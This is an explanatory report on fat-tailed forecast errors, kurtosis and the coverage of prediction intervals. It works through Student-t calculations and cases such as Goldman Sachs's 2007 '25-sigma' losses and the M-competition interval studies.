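# Fat tails and rare extreme events in forecasting: interval coverage, the choice of error distribution and the black-swan idea

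## What are forecast intervals, kurtosis and fat tails?

A forecast interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Economists use such intervals for forecasts of inflation, and retailers use them for forecasts of sales. The width depends on how large the forecaster's errors usually are and on the shape of their distribution, meaning how often errors of each size occur. Many forecasters assume the normal distribution, or bell curve, under which an error several times the usual size almost never happens. In many real series, such errors are much more common. Statisticians say that these series have fat tails, where the tails are the two far ends of the distribution, which contain the largest errors.

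Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, brought the topic to a wide public with his book *The Black Swan* (2007). A black swan, in his sense, is an event that is unexpected, has an extreme impact and is explained only afterwards. The statistics behind the topic are older and fairly simple, and a small invented example is enough to define the terms.

### A year of forecasts

Suppose a wholesaler forecasts its sales one month ahead, in thousands of crates, and compares each forecast with what it then sold.

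| Month | Forecast | Sold | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 101 | +1 |
| February | 98 | 96 | −2 |
| March | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| April | 104 | 107 | +3 |
| May | 105 | 104 | −1 |
| June | 107 | 109 | +2 |
| July | 108 | 106 | −2 |
| August | 106 | 107 | +1 |
| September | 104 | 101 | −3 |
| October | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| November | 105 | 107 | +2 |
| December | 110 | 109 | −1 |

A residual, or forecast error, is the difference between what happened and what the model forecast. Some statisticians distinguish the two terms. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) uses "residual" only for the difference between a fitted model and the data it was fitted to, and "forecast error" for the difference between a forecast and a later value. The wholesaler's residuals are forecast errors in this sense, since each forecast was made before the month it covers.

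The standard deviation, or sigma, is the usual measure of spread. The twelve residuals average zero, so the wholesaler squares each one, averages the squares and takes the square root. The squares add up to 38, their average is 3.17, and the standard deviation is 1.78. (Software often divides by eleven instead of twelve, which gives 1.86.)

A quantile is the value at or below which a given share of the distribution lies. Three of the twelve residuals, a quarter of them, are −2 or lower, so −2 is the 25% quantile of this list.

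### How the usual interval works

A 95% interval should leave out 2.5% of outcomes at each end. Its limits are therefore the forecast plus the 2.5% quantile of the errors and the forecast plus the 97.5% quantile. Twelve residuals are too few to show where those quantiles are, because the single worst month already makes up 8% of the list. The standard formula gets round the shortage by borrowing the quantiles of the normal distribution:

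forecast ± z × standard deviation of the errors

The value of z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because a normal distribution has 2.5% of its probability beyond 1.96 standard deviations on each side. An 80% interval uses 1.28 and a 99% interval uses 2.58. If the wholesaler forecasts 102 for next January, the margin is 1.96 × 1.78, or about 3.5, and the 95% interval runs from 98.5 to 105.5.

The standard deviation comes from the wholesaler's own records, but the 1.96 assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. Chatfield advises forecasters to check that the errors are at least roughly normal before they use the formula. If the tails are heavy, they can replace 1.96 with a figure from the observed residuals or from a distribution with heavier tails. The formula also centers the interval on the forecast, which is right only if the errors average zero and are distributed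 symmetrically. It also treats the model's estimated parameters as exact, which Chatfield thinks is usually harmless but may not be with fewer than about 50 observations.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. Hyndman writes in *Forecasting in R* that 95% intervals should contain 95% of future observations. That intended share is the nominal coverage, and the share later observed is the actual coverage. All twelve residuals in the table lie within 3.5 of zero, so the actual coverage here is 100%. This barely tests the intervals, because their width was calculated from the same months.

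If a dock strike cuts October sales to 91 and nothing else changes, that month's residual becomes −12. With the margin still at 3.5, eleven of the twelve months fall inside the interval, and coverage drops to 92%. Conditional coverage is the coverage given what the forecaster knew when making the forecast, for instance that a strike was already under way. It can be poor even when the average over all months is close to 95%.

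Each interval's stated coverage also applies to only one month. Chatfield warns that with a set of separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one outcome falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. For twelve months with independent errors, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

### Kurtosis, with and without the strike

The standard deviation does register the strike: it rises from 1.78 to 3.76. Kurtosis registers it far more strongly. Vidmar and Vratanar (2025), in *Severe problems with kurtosis*, give the standard definition, in which μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation:

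kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴

excess kurtosis = kurtosis − 3

Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the deviations from the mean, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of exactly 3, so most software subtracts 3 and reports the excess.

For the year without the strike, the two residuals of size 3 contribute 81 each to the sum of fourth powers, the four of size 2 contribute 16 each, and the four of size 1 contribute 1 each. The sum is 230 and the average is 19.17. Dividing by σ⁴, which is 3.17² or about 10.03, gives a kurtosis of 1.91 and an excess kurtosis of −1.09. With the strike, the mean residual moves to −1, so October's residual is 11 below the mean and contributes 11⁴, or 14,641, to the sum.

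| | Without strike | With strike |
|---|---|---|
| Mean residual | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 38 | 170 |
| Standard deviation | 1.78 | 3.76 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 230 | 15,110 |
| October's part of that sum | 0 | 14,641 |
| Kurtosis | 1.91 | 6.27 |
| Excess kurtosis | −1.09 | 3.27 |

October accounts for 71% of the sum of squared deviations and 97% of the sum of fourth powers. The ten months within one standard deviation of the mean together account for only 1.4% of the sum of fourth powers, because a deviation of half a standard deviation, raised to the fourth power, adds 0.06, while one of three standard deviations adds 81.

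For most of the twentieth century, textbooks nonetheless taught that kurtosis measures how pointed the middle of a distribution is. Westfall (2014) set out to end this in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, which argues that kurtosis is almost no guide to the peak and that its "only unambiguous interpretation is in terms of tail extremity". This means either outliers already present in a sample or a probability distribution's propensity to produce them. Westfall supports the argument with counterexamples and shows that values within one standard deviation of the mean usually contribute only a small part of the total kurtosis, as they do for the wholesaler.

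William Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student", related kurtosis to tails as early as 1927. In a paper that Vidmar and Vratanar quote, he wrote that curves with kurtosis above 3 have longer tails than the normal curve and curves with kurtosis below 3 have shorter ones. He illustrated the low-kurtosis curve with a drawing of a platypus and the high-kurtosis curve with two kangaroos. Vidmar and Vratanar suspect that this joke confused later readers more than it helped them.

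Balanda and MacGillivray (1988), in *Kurtosis*, had proposed a looser definition of kurtosis as the movement of probability from the "shoulders" of a distribution into both its centre and its tails. This can be reconciled with Westfall's account. Adding a run of perfectly forecast months to the wholesaler's record raises kurtosis without adding an outlier, because the quiet months shrink the standard deviation and the strike then lies more standard deviations from the mean. Westfall's reading is more useful for someone who builds intervals out of standard deviations.

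Kurtosis does not determine how a distribution's tails behave far from the centre. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, the error is zero 99% of the time and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 97, yet it can never exceed 10 in size. The second is a mixture in which 99.9% of the probability lies evenly between −1 and 1 and the remaining 0.1% follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. Its excess kurtosis is about −1, lower than the normal's. But at a value of 4, nearly seven standard deviations out, its density is about 310,000 times that of a normal distribution with the same variance. A low kurtosis therefore does not rule out extreme forecast errors. Estimates of kurtosis from data are also unstable, and Vidmar and Vratanar think a reliable one takes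 thousands of observations.

### What "fat-tailed" means

Authors define "fat-tailed" differently. In its loosest sense, it means more prone to large deviations than the normal distribution. Taleb's textbook *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls distributions with a higher kurtosis than the normal "starter" fat tails, but draws the real border between thin and fat at the subexponential class. Roughly, a distribution is subexponential if a very large sum of two independent draws almost always comes from one huge draw rather than from two fairly large ones. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) follows a stricter convention, in which only power-law tails are fat. In that convention, "heavy-tailed" is the wider term for distributions whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential, including the subexponential ones.

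In this report, a fat tail is one that gives large deviations more probability than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. This definition is the relevant one for a forecaster who multiplies a standard deviation by 1.96 to get a forecast interval. The stricter condition is called a power-law tail. Three well-known distributions show how much the choice of definition matters. One of them, the lognormal, is the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal.

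| Condition on the tail | Laplace | Lognormal (upper tail) | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| More large deviations than a normal of equal standard deviation | yes | yes | yes |
| Falls more slowly than any exponential | no | yes | yes |
| Power law | no | no | yes |

In a power-law tail, the probability of exceeding x falls like x to the power −α:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α) for large x

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 3, doubling the size of a miss divides its probability by 2³, or 8, at any point in the tail. Under a normal distribution, each doubling divides the probability by a much larger factor than the one before. The general definition, as in *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026), replaces the constant C with a function L(x). L may vary, as a logarithm does, provided that L(tx)/L(t) approaches 1 as t grows. The meaning of "tail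 index" differs between papers. The epidemics paper uses it for 1/α, so there a larger index means a fatter tail.

The tail index α also determines which moments of a distribution are finite. The k-th moment is the average of the k-th power of the distribution's values. The mean is the first moment, the variance depends on the second and kurtosis depends on the fourth. With a power-law tail, the density falls like x^(−α−1), so values near x contribute about x^(k−α−1) to the k-th moment. The sum of these contributions out to infinity is finite only if k is less than α. Kurtosis is therefore finite only if α is above 4, the variance only if α is above 2 and the mean only if α is above 1.

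The wholesaler can compute a sample kurtosis and standard deviation from any list of residuals, but if the true tail index is 3, the sample kurtosis will not settle on a finite value as years of data accumulate. If the index is below 2, neither will the sample standard deviation, so the usual interval formula multiplies 1.96 by an unstable estimate.

### The Student-t distribution

Forecasters who want a bell curve with power-law tails most often turn to the Student-t distribution, which carries Gosset's pen name. Its shape depends on one parameter, the degrees of freedom, written ν (nu). *Stein's Method of Moments* (2023) gives the density of the standard version, which one can write as

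f(x) = c × (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), with c = 1 / (√ν × B(ν/2, 1/2))

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that here only makes the total probability equal 1. When x is large, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and the density falls like x^(−ν−1). The probability of exceeding x then falls like x^(−ν), so the degrees of freedom are the tail index. As ν grows, the curve approaches the normal.

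The variance is ν/(ν − 2), which follows from the general moment formula in *Renormalization of divergent moment in probability theory* (2022) and is finite only if ν exceeds 2. *The Ups and Downs of Modeling Financial Time Series* (2008) gives the kurtosis as 3(ν − 2)/(ν − 4). Subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of 6/(ν − 4), which is finite only if ν exceeds 4.

| Degrees of freedom ν | Variance | Standard deviation | Excess kurtosis |
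|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.73 | not finite |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 30 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

To use Student's t distribution for real errors, a forecaster shifts it to the right centre and multiplies it by a scale s. The standard deviation is then s × √(ν/(ν − 2)), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is 1.73 times the scale, so any comparison with a normal distribution has to match the standard deviations, not the scales.

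Forecasters usually fit ν to the whole set of residuals, because calculating it from the kurtosis alone works poorly. Setting the wholesaler's excess kurtosis of 3.27 equal to 6/(ν − 4) gives a ν of about 5.8, but without the strike the excess is negative, and no Student-t distribution fits it. Any positive excess also gives a ν above 4, so the method can never give the lower values that correspond to the fattest tails.

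*Moments of Student's t-distribution* (2019) derives the Student-t in another way, which suggests where fat tails might come from. It mixes normal distributions that share a centre but differ in variance. Each month's error comes from a normal distribution whose variance is random (the inverse of the variance follows a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities). The error is normal once the month's variance is known, but the errors from calm and turbulent months taken together have a power-law tail. The extremes come mostly from the few months with a very large variance.

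## How much more likely are moves beyond three standard deviations?

Under a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a move of more than three standard deviations is about five times as likely as under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. A move of more than five standard deviations is over 5,000 times as likely. The table gives the chance that an outcome lands more than a given distance from the mean, in either direction. Fits to daily stock returns often give between 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, so the last two columns are realistic for those returns.

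| Distance from the mean | Normal | Student-t, ν = 5 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.27% | 1.17% | 1.38% |
| 4 sigma | 0.0063% | 0.36% | 0.62% |
| 5 sigma | 0.00006% | 0.13% | 0.32% |
| 6 sigma | 0.0000002% | 0.057% | 0.19% |
| 10 sigma | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹% | 0.005% | 0.042% |

To work out one entry, take 5 sigma with ν = 3. The standard Student-t distribution then has a variance of 3, so five standard deviations come to 5 × √3, or 8.66, on its own scale. For ν = 3 there is an exact formula, in which k is the number of standard deviations:

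P(more than k sigma from the mean) = 1 − (2/π) × [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)]

With k = 5, arctan k is 1.3734 and k/(1 + k²) is 5/26, or 0.1923. Their sum is 1.5657, and multiplying it by 2/π gives 0.99676. The probability of a move beyond five standard deviations is therefore 0.00324, or 0.32%. Such a move is expected on one day in 309, or once every 1.2 years at 250 trading days a year. Under the normal distribution, it is expected on one day in 1.74 million, or once every 7,000 years.

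| Average wait, daily data | Normal | Student-t, ν = 5 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1.5 years | 4 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 sigma | 63 years | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 5 sigma | 7,000 years | 3 years | 1.2 years |
| 6 sigma | 2 million years | 7 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 sigma | 2.6 × 10²⁰ years | 81 years | 9.5 years |

These waits are averages that assume each day is independent of the others. In real markets, large moves tend to come close together because volatility changes. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.36% on November 5, 2026 (Stevenson, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*, 2026) and 3.97% on November 20 (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff*, 2026). The daily standard deviation of US stock returns has been about 1% over the long run, so both were moves of roughly four sigma.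 Under the normal distribution, the average wait for such a day is 63 years. With ν = 3 it is eight months, but two within about two weeks would still be unusual.

### Why the gap widens so fast

The normal density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), and because x is squared, each further step into the tail divides the exceedance probability by a larger factor. That factor is 43 from 3 to 4 standard deviations, 110 from 4 to 5, and 290 from 5 to 6. For the Student-t distribution with ν = 3, the same three steps divide the probability by 2.2, 1.9 and 1.7. These factors shrink because the distribution's tail approximately follows a power law, so the drop in probability depends on the proportional increase in distance, which falls from a third between 3 and 4 to a fifth between 5 and 6.

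Because the two curves have equal standard deviations, they stay fairly close together at 3 sigma. Measured in standard deviations, the squared deviations of any distribution must average 1. Every outcome beyond 3 sigma has a squared deviation above 9, so no distribution can have more than a ninth of its outcomes there. This maximum of 11% is 41 times the normal's 0.27%. At 5 sigma the maximum is one in 25, or 4%, which is about 70,000 times the normal's figure. The Student-t values are well below both maximums.

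A fatter tail can even make 3-sigma moves rarer. With ν = 2.1, the chance of exceeding 3 sigma is only about 0.4%, less than a third of the figure for ν = 3, because the largest outcomes inflate the standard deviation so much that 3 sigma is a far bigger move. The chance of exceeding a threshold is higher with ν = 2.1 than with ν = 3 only if the threshold is above about 12 sigma. Counting 3-sigma days is therefore a poor way to judge how fat a tail is.

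### Where the extra probability comes from

The extra probability in the tails and the centre comes from the shoulders of the distribution, the regions at moderate distances from the mean.

| Share of outcomes | Normal | Student-t, ν = 5 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 sigma | 68.3% | 74.7% | 81.8% |
| 1 to 2 sigma | 27.2% | 20.4% | 14.1% |
| 2 to 3 sigma | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Beyond 3 sigma | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

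*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* explains this pattern with an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one with a standard deviation a little below the original's and one with a standard deviation a little above it. The mixture's curve is higher than the original wherever the normal density is a convex function of the standard deviation, meaning that an increase and an equal decrease in the standard deviation raise the density on average. Setting the second derivative to zero gives, for a standard deviation of 1,

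x⁴ − 5x² + 2 = 0

and the solutions are about 0.66 and 2.1 on each side of the mean. The density rises inside 0.66 sigma, falls between there and 2.1 sigma, and rises again beyond that. Taleb lets the tails begin at that outer crossing, where the shoulders end. For a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and the same standard deviation as the normal, the curves cross at about 0.63 and 2.8 sigma.

A fat-tailed series therefore looks calmer than a normal one most of the time. With ν = 3, more than four days in five stay within one standard deviation, against about two in three for the normal. Someone watching only a few months of such a series could easily think the standard deviation was too large. The probability of a move beyond 2 sigma is almost the same for both distributions, so the usual 95% interval is affected much less than the 5-sigma figures might suggest.

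### Goldman Sachs in August 2007

By August 2007, the flagship hedge fund of the investment bank Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value so far that year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained the loss by saying the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Press commentators took this to mean an event that should happen once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how long the wait would be if losses followed a normal distribution. They counted only losses, so their waits are twice as long as the two-sided ones above.

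| Size of loss | Average wait under the normal distribution |
|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years |
| 4 sigma | 126 years |
| 5 sigma | 13,900 years |
| 6 sigma | 4 million years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years |
| 8 sigma | 6.4 trillion years |
| 10 sigma | 5.2 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

An 8-sigma loss already needs far longer than the age of the universe. Excel could not handle anything beyond 7 sigma, and the standard function in the mathematical software MATLAB returned zero from 9 sigma on, so they wrote their own from a series approximation. Its leading term is

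P(loss beyond x sigma) ≈ e^(−x²/2) ÷ (x × √(2π))

For x = 25, the exponent is −312.5 and the numerator is about 1.9 × 10⁻¹³⁶. Dividing by 62.7 gives a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻¹³⁸ per day. The press figure of once in 100,000 years corresponds to a loss of about 5.4 sigma. Dowd and colleagues compare the chance of a single 25-sigma loss to that of winning the UK lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. One of the researchers polled students and colleagues at Nottingham University Business School. Nobody had any idea of the true probability, and most thought such an event would happen more often than once in 100,000 years.

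Fat tails could explain a reported 25-sigma loss. Under a Student-t distribution with ν = 5, a loss that large should occur about once in 15,000 years, and with ν = 3 about once in 300, so a bank that reported one such day might only have been unlucky. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this explanation in a footnote, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. This holds for their example, a probability of about 10⁻³⁶, but a Student-t distribution moves the decimal point much further.

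If the days are independent, two consecutive 25-sigma losses with ν = 3 should occur about once in 22 million years, and three about once in 1.6 trillion. (The paper's text puts the probability of two in a row under the normal distribution at about 10⁻²⁷¹, but that figure comes from squaring a percentage as if it were a probability. The correct figure is about 10⁻²⁷⁵.) So a fatter tail with a fixed standard deviation does not explain what Viniar described. Either the losses had a common cause or the standard deviation was far too small for that week, and probably both were true.

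Khandani and Lo (2007) propose such a cause in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* The funds in trouble were mostly "market-neutral", meaning they bought some stocks and bet against others in similar amounts, so that gains and losses from moves in the whole market should largely cancel out. They chose the stocks with quantitative models, many of which favored similar stocks. Khandani and Lo think one or more large portfolios of this kind had to be sold quickly on August 7 and 8. The seller may have needed cash because of losses on loans and mortgages, for example to meet a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral).

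Closing such a portfolio means selling the stocks it owns and buying back the ones it has bet against. Both kinds of trade move prices against every other fund with the same positions. On August 7 and 8 those funds lost heavily while the overall stock market barely moved. As losses passed their statistical thresholds for extreme returns, many funds cut their positions too, which pushed prices further the same way. On August 10 prices rebounded strongly, though not fully, and funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

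The rebound is good evidence for forced selling, because prices would have had little reason to recover within days if investors had learned something bad about the companies. The rest of the evidence is indirect, since Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records. They simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks and bets against the best, with larger positions in the stocks furthest from the average. It lost heavily in the same week, but had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier hedge-fund crisis. In the years between, investors had put much more money into such strategies and returns had fallen, so funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative, but their explanation accounts for the run of bad days, which independent draws from a fat-tailed distribution do not.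 It also shows why a standard deviation taken from earlier years could be badly wrong, since those years contained no week in which so many funds with so much borrowed money sold the same stocks.

### What a 10-sigma event is evidence of

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in the summer of 1998, and at least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies a principle that Taleb calls Wittgenstein's ruler, under which someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than about the table. The size of a sigma came from a model, so a loss of 10 sigma may be a sign that the model was wrong.

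Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. If the only two candidates are a normal distribution and a fat-tailed one, then

odds on the normal after the event = odds before × P(event | normal) ÷ P(event | fat-tailed)

Under the normal distribution, the chance of a loss beyond 10 sigma is 1 in 1.31 × 10²³. Under Taleb's fat-tailed candidate, a Student-t distribution with ν = 2, it is 1 in 203. This comparison favors the fat-tailed distribution because its variance is infinite at ν = 2, so Taleb can match only the scales of the two distributions, not their standard deviations. With ν = 3 and equal standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 4,800. The next table gives the probability that the distribution is normal, given one such loss.

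| Probability of the normal before | After, against ν = 2 | After, against ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 99.9% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 99.9999% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The fairer comparison changes the answer by a factor of about 23, which is too small to affect the conclusion. Even a risk manager who was 99.9999% sure that losses were normally distributed should give up that belief after one 10-sigma loss. Only someone who gave it a probability of exactly 1 could keep it, since no evidence can change that probability.

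Taleb goes further and suggests rejecting the normal distribution after any event beyond 4 or 5 standard deviations. This rule is sound at 5 for most records of daily data, but at 4 it depends on the length of the record. In ten years, or 2,500 trading days, a normal distribution has about a 15% chance of producing at least one 4-sigma move, while a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 should produce about 15, so a single 4-sigma day in that period would favor the normal over that Student-t.

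The calculation also leaves out other ways for the model to be wrong. Suppose the errors are normal but their true standard deviation is five times the model's. A reported 10-sigma loss is then a 2-sigma loss, with a chance of 1 in 44, about 100 times the chance under ν = 3. By Bayes's rule, the loss is therefore strong evidence against the model that supplied the sigma, but a forecaster cannot tell from one extreme event whether the model had the wrong shape or the wrong width.

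The Swiss franc is a clear case of a wrong width. Switzerland held the franc to a fixed link with the euro from 2011 until January 2015. When the link ended, Harvey Schwartz, Viniar's successor at Goldman Sachs, described a "20-plus standard deviation" event. Kay (2015), an economist writing in the *Financial Times*, says that some banks had estimated the currency's volatility from its past daily movements, and some had even used data from the years of the link, when the authorities were restricting those movements. Kay compares betting against the franc in those years to driving too close to the car in front, which works on most days but is likely to end in a crash eventually. In Kay's view, extreme outcomes come much more often from "off-model" events, which the modellers had left out, than from very unlikely events that the model had included.

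### Six sigma in Tokyo, January 2026

Politicians now make such claims too. On January 20, 2026, Japanese government bond prices fell so sharply that the 40-year yield passed 4%, a record, according to Treasury & Risk's *Treasuries Slide Amid Japan Rout and Greenland Tiff* (2026). US government bonds fell as well. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the selloff that day in a television interview from Davos, Bloomberg's *Bessent Gets in Touch With Japan as Treasuries Get Roiled* (2026) reported. Bessent said the Japanese market had had "a six standard deviation move", according to BeInCrypto's *How Bessent Played Japan*.

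A daily move of this size should happen once in 2 million years under a normal distribution, but once in seven years under a Student-t distribution with ν = 5 and once in about two years with ν = 3. Bessent cited the move when investors were worried about President Trump's threats over Greenland, and said the trouble in Japan had begun earlier. BeInCrypto argues that this turned attention away from the dispute.

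Thin trading is a more ordinary explanation for the size of the move. Bloomberg's *Charting the Global Economy* (2026) reports that just $280 million of trading set off the rout in a $7.2 trillion market. When few people are willing to trade, a modest sale can move prices a long way, so a standard deviation calculated from busier months will understate how large the moves can be.

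## Do fat tails make forecast intervals too narrow?

If the forecaster knows the true standard deviation, fat tails make 99% and 99.9% intervals too narrow, leave the 95% interval almost right and make 50% and 80% intervals too wide. The table shows the actual coverage of intervals from the usual formula, forecast ± z × standard deviation, when the errors follow a Student-t distribution.

| Nominal coverage | z | Actual coverage, ν = 5 | Actual coverage, ν = 3 |
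|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 57.6% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 1.282 | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 1.645 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 95% | 1.960 | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 99% | 2.576 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 3.291 | 99.2% | 98.9% |

For ν = 5, the chance of landing within k standard deviations of the mean has an exact formula:

P(within k sigma) = (2/π) × [θ + sin θ × (cos θ + ⅔ cos³ θ)], with θ = arctan(k/√3)

For the 95% interval, k is 1.96, so θ is 0.847, its sine is 0.749 and its cosine is 0.662. The bracket is 0.847 + 0.749 × (0.662 + 0.194) = 1.488. Multiplying by 2/π gives 0.947.

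Fat-tailed errors fall close to the mean more often than normal errors do, so a narrow interval based on the normal distribution contains more of them than its nominal coverage implies. This excess shrinks as the interval widens and reaches zero at 1.89 standard deviations for ν = 5 and at 2.10 for ν = 3, where the nominal coverage is 94.2% and 96.4%. Wider intervals than these cover too little. The 95% interval is nearly right only because 95% is close to both figures.

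With ν = 5, a 99% interval misses about twice as often as it should, and a 99.9% interval about eight times as often. To cover 99.9% of outcomes, the interval would have to reach 5.3 standard deviations on each side instead of 3.3. An 80% interval, which a retailer might use to plan stock, is instead 12% wider than it needs to be.

Coverage also doesn't measure how far errors fall outside the interval. A normal error that falls outside the 95% interval is on average 0.38 standard deviations beyond the limit. For t-distributed errors with ν = 5, the average is 0.73, almost twice as far, although misses are hardly more frequent.

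### How often real 95% intervals miss

In practice, 95% intervals usually contain far fewer than 94.7% of outcomes. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, tested them on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a comparison of forecasting methods that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982. Gardner used exponential smoothing methods, which give recent observations more weight than old ones. He withheld the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, then counted how many of them fell inside the normal intervals.

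| Steps ahead | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 86.2% |
| 6 | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| 18 | 70.2% | 74.4% |
| All | 72.7% | 78.2% |

Coverage is higher at 12 steps than at 6 partly because forecasts for the annual series, which had the worst coverage, stop at 6 steps. In a sample of 111 of the series, 95% intervals contained 63% of outcomes for annual data, 72% for quarterly data and 80% for monthly data. The annual series were also the shortest, with about 20 observations each for fitting the model.

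Other methods did about as badly. Gardner cites a study by Lusk and Belhadjali, who found coverage of about 80% on the same 111 series with ARMA models, which forecast from past values and past errors. Hyndman's blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow* gives coverage of 71% to 87% for exponential smoothing models, from tests that Hyndman and colleagues published in 2002.

Fat tails cannot be the main reason for shortfalls this large. If a distribution has a single peak, at most 4/(9k²) of its probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean, for any k above about 1.63 (the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality). With k = 1.96, that maximum is 11.6%. A 95% interval with the right centre and standard deviation therefore covers at least 88.4% of outcomes, however fat the tails are. Gardner's overall figure is ten points lower.

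Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence Intervals*, found more direct evidence in the same 1,001 series. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share when they fitted the models, but much higher when they forecast, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. If the normal multiplier were the main fault, the intervals should have been too narrow in both cases. Gardner found that errors were larger after the fitting period than within it, so a standard deviation calculated from the fit was too small for the forecasts.

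We can work out from the coverage how far the standard deviation is underestimated. If errors are normal, 95% intervals cover 78% of outcomes when the true standard deviation is about 1.6 times the estimate. For Student-t errors with ν = 5, the ratio has to be about 1.8, because more of the errors fall near the centre. At the 95% level, fat tails even reduce the coverage lost by underestimating the standard deviation. If the estimate is half the true value, a 95% interval covers 67% of normal errors but 74% of these Student-t errors.

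Gardner also tried replacing 1.96 with 4.47, the multiplier that Chebyshev's inequality gives for 95% coverage under any distribution with a finite variance. With a correct standard deviation, intervals that wide would cover 99.8% of outcomes for ν = 5, but Gardner's covered 96.4%. Gardner thinks they worked mainly because the extra width made up for the larger errors after the fitting period, and warns that this may not happen in other data.

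### Why the standard deviation comes out too small

Hyndman's post lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast: the random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. Forecasters generally account for only the random error, and they may misjudge it.

Estimating the standard deviation from only twelve normal errors lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 92%. Fat tails make the estimate less reliable, because much of the variance comes from rare events. For a Student t distribution with ν = 3, outcomes beyond three standard deviations make up 1.4% of the total but supply 40% of the variance. Five years of independent monthly errors have a 43% chance of containing none of these outcomes. When that happens, the estimated variance is on average 39% too low, which makes the standard deviation about 22% too small.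 The 95% interval then covers about 92% of outcomes and the 99% interval about 96%. Fat tails therefore lower the 95% interval's coverage indirectly by about three points, compared with the seventeen-point shortfall Gardner found. The shortfall can be much larger if the sample lacks extreme errors because the spread itself was temporarily low.

**Estimated parameters.** Hyndman's post uses the example of a random walk with drift, a series that moves each period by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random error. A forecaster who estimates the drift from T observations makes the same mistake about it in every future period, so the mistake accumulates:

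variance of the error h steps ahead = h × σ² × (1 + h/(T − 1))

Some software leaves out the h/(T − 1) term. This hardly matters one step ahead, but it does at longer horizons. Hyndman simulated 50 observations and forecast 40 steps ahead. At that horizon, the true standard deviation is √(1 + 40/49), or about 1.35, times the value calculated without the term. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller value covers only about 85% of outcomes, even though the model is correct and the errors are normal.

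Analysts often try many models, keep the one that fits best and then calculate intervals as if they had known from the start that it was true. Chatfield points out that this makes the fit look better than it is. Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data and found that the standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. More complicated networks fitted the original data better, but the ratio between the two standard deviations was even larger.

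Forecasts also depend on the choice of model. Chatfield describes a study by Draper of ten econometric models used to forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their intervals often differed widely, and none contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty within the selected model. The full standard deviation was therefore about √5, or 2.2, times the one a forecaster using a single model would report.

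**Forecasts of other variables.** A model that predicts sales from fuel prices also needs a forecast of fuel prices. An interval that treats the future price as known leaves out the error in that forecast. Chatfield gives this as one reason models with several variables can forecast worse than models that use only the series' own past.

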